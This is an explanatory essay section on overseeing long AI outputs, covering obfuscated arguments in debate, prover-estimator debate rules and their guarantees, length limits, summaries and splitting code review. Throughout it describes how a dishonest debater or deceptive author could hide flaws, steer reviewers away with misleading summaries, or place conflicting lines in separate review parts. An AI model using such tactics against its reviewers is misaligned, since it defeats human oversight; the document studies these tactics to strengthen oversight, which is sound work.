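Debate works in the code example because the opponent knows where the problem is. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found that debate can fail when the opponent doesn't know. They ran debates between people, mostly on physics questions, and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win unfairly. They could not fix one problem, which they called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters knew the argument contained a mistake, but neither could find it.

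Their simplest example concerns a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can prove that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims the number is prime, and argues it has no factor below some value *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows one of these claims must be false, but would have to factor the number to say which, and nobody can do that in a reasonable time. If the dishonest debater divides each range into smaller ones, the argument gets longer and the honest debater still can't point to the mistake.

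Barnes and Christiano say that this trick would probably not fool a judge, because the two sides' arguments look so different. The physics arguments were more worrying. To build one, a debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if the conclusion is right and has about an even chance of being true if the conclusion is wrong. The debater doesn't need to know whether the claim is true. After repeating this many times, the debater has either defended a true conclusion or collected enough false claims to support almost anything.

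Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and neither debater can locate it. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and would have to check 500 for an even chance. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, ten checks that find no error raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to only 50.3%.

The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can look the same. A dishonest debater can claim that a sound 1,000-step argument must contain a mistake that is too hard to find. In two of the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the debaters' probabilities for any single final claim differed by no more than about four percentage points. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

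Arguments are easier to judge when a few mistakes don't invalidate them. If a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, checking ten random steps of a failed argument has about a 65% chance of finding a mistake. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can justify trust in an argument only if the argument is this robust, or short enough that checking random steps would probably find a single flaw.

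An obfuscated argument therefore differs from a flaw hidden only by length, because the opponent has no specific line to point to. In the refund program, a model can quickly read all 800 lines and find the wrong one. Once it points to line 640, the judge can see the mistake, so a capable and honest opponent largely solves the problem of length.

Many real cases may fall between these extremes. An author who plants an error knows where it is, but a weaker opponent may not find it. To the judge, this case looks the same as an obfuscated argument, although a stronger opponent could still find the error.

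### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with new debate rules under which the opponent doesn't need to locate the flaw. They call the author the *prover* and the opponent the *estimator*.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely it is to be true. The prover's initial reward is higher if the estimator agrees with the answer.
2. The prover divides the argument into smaller claims, and the estimator gives a probability for each.
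3. The prover picks one of these claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The two then divide that claim in the same way.
4. In the last round, a person judges one small claim directly.

Each round before the last is scored by comparing the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by its new estimates for the claim's parts. The prover gains if the two differ in the direction it predicted and loses if they differ in the opposite one. In the last round, the person's judgement replaces the new estimates. The estimator gains whatever the prover loses, and later rounds count for more.

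Suppose the prover defends the 1,000-step argument with one flaw that neither side can locate. The estimator labels the conclusion false, so the prover gets no initial reward. The prover divides the argument into ten blocks of 100 steps, and the estimator gives each block a 10% chance of containing the flaw. The prover then divides one block into ten parts, and the estimator gives each part a 1% chance. When the prover divides one of those parts into single steps, the estimator gives each step a 0.1% chance.

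If the prover argues that the estimator is too pessimistic about the last step, it will be right 99.9% of the time, because nearly every step is correct. But it gains little when it is right, since the estimate was off by only 0.1 percentage points. When it is wrong, it loses 999 times as much. On average the prover gains nothing, so training would not reward it for making the argument.

A dishonest estimator can use the same numbers against a 1,000-step argument in which every step is correct. The estimator is still off by only 0.1 points on the step that the judge checks, so the honest prover earns almost nothing. The two cases are indistinguishable under the rules, which favor rejecting both arguments.

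Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest prover can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. They measure stability with a number, ρ. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. An argument with ten parts that all have to be true has a ρ of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each part can make the conclusion certainly false.

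The paper's example of a more stable argument is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so each would need a 25% chance of being wrong before the conclusion was sure to change. Here ρ is 4, regardless of the number of studies.

For code, this means the author has to supply enough tests that the judgment of whether the program works doesn't depend on any single one. If the code is hard to follow and the tests are poor, the estimator can give the author's claims low probabilities without finding a bug. The refund reviewer does something similar by sending back 800 confusing lines unread.

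Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover is guaranteed a minimum average reward, whatever the estimator does, if it has a stable argument and can correctly answer every smaller claim. They also prove that some estimator with limited extra computation can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low, even if the argument is obfuscated. This second result doesn't need the stability assumption, so the method should be safe but not useful when arguments are unstable.

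The guarantees concern average rewards in training, so the judge could still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate. The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is about 64 debates if ρ is 4 and about 1,000 if ρ is 10, ignoring constant factors. Debate therefore offers little advantage over checking every step of a 1,000-step argument when every step must be right.

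The estimator's extra computation could also be large. The upper bound in the proof includes a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. A trained model may need much less computation than this. But the proof shows only that a good estimator exists, not that training would find one, because it builds the estimator by a procedure that would need to know the correct answers in advance.

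The proof also assumes that the estimator can use the prover's abilities, so it doesn't cover a weak but trusted model that has to assess the claims of a much stronger one.

The main theorem in an early version of the paper was wrong because of how the authors had defined stability. Three of them found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses a different definition. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since studied the stability condition further and connected it to an existing measure in the mathematics of computation.

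There is still little evidence about how prover-estimator debate would work in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments and leave training models with it to future work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* lists debate experiments with language models, but these are from 2023 and 2024, before anyone had proposed the method.

Prover-estimator debate may solve only part of the original problem. Barnes and Christiano wanted to accept honest long arguments and reject obfuscated ones. The method rejects obfuscated arguments, which improves safety because a dishonest author no longer gains from confusion, but it also rejects any honest argument that depends on every step. Its usefulness therefore depends on how often important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

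Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where one wrong step matters, and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They acknowledge that debaters might exploit consistent mistakes in human judgement, or hide information in how they divide up an argument.

### Limits on length

A simpler remedy is to reject work that exceeds a length limit. In the search model, if the refund program had 200 lines instead of 800, the reviewer's chance of finding the error in ten minutes would rise from about 6% to about 24%. A limit also makes padding easier to notice and gives an author a reason to remove it.

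This works only if the total amount of work gets smaller. If an author divides the 800 lines into four changes of 200 lines and the reviewer has ten minutes for all four, the chance of finding the error is still about 6%. If the reviewer takes ten minutes for each, the chance rises because of the extra 30 minutes. In Baum and colleagues' experiment, developers caught a similar mistake about twice as often in a small change as in a large one, which supports keeping changes small. But the experiment didn't test what happens when an author has to shorten or divide a particular piece of work.

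The main drawback of limiting the length of explanations and arguments is that authors leave out premises, such as how the refund program counts the days. In the study by Friedman and colleagues, participants rejected the smallest share of wrong answers when the answers were short, although that evidence is weak.

A strict length limit can also rule out honest answers. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts can often be 90% sure of something without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check. Experts rely on concepts and experience that take many steps to explain. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI. A model may be able to reach an answer in a few steps even when an argument that a person could check step by step is too long for the model to write.

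Limits therefore seem better suited to code than to arguments, because a reviewer can ask for a simpler program that does the same job. Limiting how much an author can submit at once is also safer than limiting how much the author can explain, because a reviewer can skip an unnecessary explanation but may need one that was left out.

### Summaries

A summary lets the reviewer decide what to read closely. If it shows that the refund rule is in lines 600 to 700, the reviewer can spend all ten minutes there. In the search model, this raises the chance of finding the error on line 640 from about 6% to about 42%.

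But a summary can leave out the error or direct the reviewer away from it. A deceptive author could describe the refund rule vaguely and recommend a close look at the shipping rates. An honest author who hasn't noticed the mistake would also leave it out. Saunders and colleagues' results suggest that people are not good at catching misleading summaries. Workers without a critic found the planted flaw in only 27% of them, although they had the original passage and unlimited time.

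Those workers were checking the summary, but a busy reviewer would probably read it instead of the original. The workers might have done better with a program, because they could run tests, or they might have done worse, because programs are harder to understand than the stories and articles that made up most of the experiment's passages. Either way, checking a summary properly uses up some of the time it saves.

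Someone other than the author could write the summary, so that a deceptive author doesn't control what it leaves out. The reviewer could also ask for specific commitments. Barnes and Christiano used a similar rule against debaters who made vague statements and later changed what they meant. The opponent could question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued, and show the judge any contradictions.

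A reviewer could similarly ask separate copies of a model what the program does on particular days, then run the program to check their answers. But the reviewer still has to think to ask about day 30.

### Splitting work into parts

Dividing long work among several reviewers gives each one less to read. It also increases the total time spent reviewing, which may explain most of the benefit. The table uses the search model to compare three ways of reviewing 1,000 lines, ignoring fatigue. To catch an error that involves two lines, such as the two conflicting ways of counting the day of purchase, a reviewer has to notice both, and they could be anywhere in the program.

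| Way of reviewing 1,000 lines (illustrative) | Total time | Chance of catching an error in one line | Chance of catching an error across two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, one hour | 1 hour | 28% | 8% |
| One reviewer, five hours | 5 hours | 80% | 64% |
| Five reviewers, each with 200 lines | 5 hours | 80% | 13% |

Five reviewers who each check one part of a program catch as many single-line errors as one reviewer with the same total time, but far fewer errors that involve two lines. The two lines are in different parts about 80% of the time, and then no reviewer sees both. Each reviewer may correctly approve their own part even though the program as a whole is wrong.

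If fatigue made a single reviewer work at half speed after the first hour, the chances in the middle row would fall to 62% and 38%. Splitting would then be clearly better for single-line errors but still much worse for errors across two lines.

Evidence from AI reviewers supports the concern about missing context. Trębacz and colleagues compared a GPT-5 reviewer that saw only the changed lines with one that could also look through the rest of the code and run it. The second reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from seeing more code and how much from running it. CriticGPT's tests don't resolve this either, because they covered only short programs and didn't examine bugs spread over many lines.

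Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make a series of claims that were each correct but misleading together. Because the honest debater had to dispute one claim at a time, they had nothing to object to. Barnes and Christiano then added a question to every round about which overall answer the claims supported, so the honest debater could challenge the combination.

A team could do something similar by having one person check how the parts fit together. In the refund program, that person would look at how each part counts days and could skip the shipping rates. The reviewers, not the author, should also decide where to divide the work, because a deceptive author could put the two conflicting lines in different parts.

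Critic models may be most useful when distant parts of a long output contradict each other, because a model can read the whole output and point to the two lines that conflict. The reviewer would then need to compare only those two lines, even if they are 600 lines apart.
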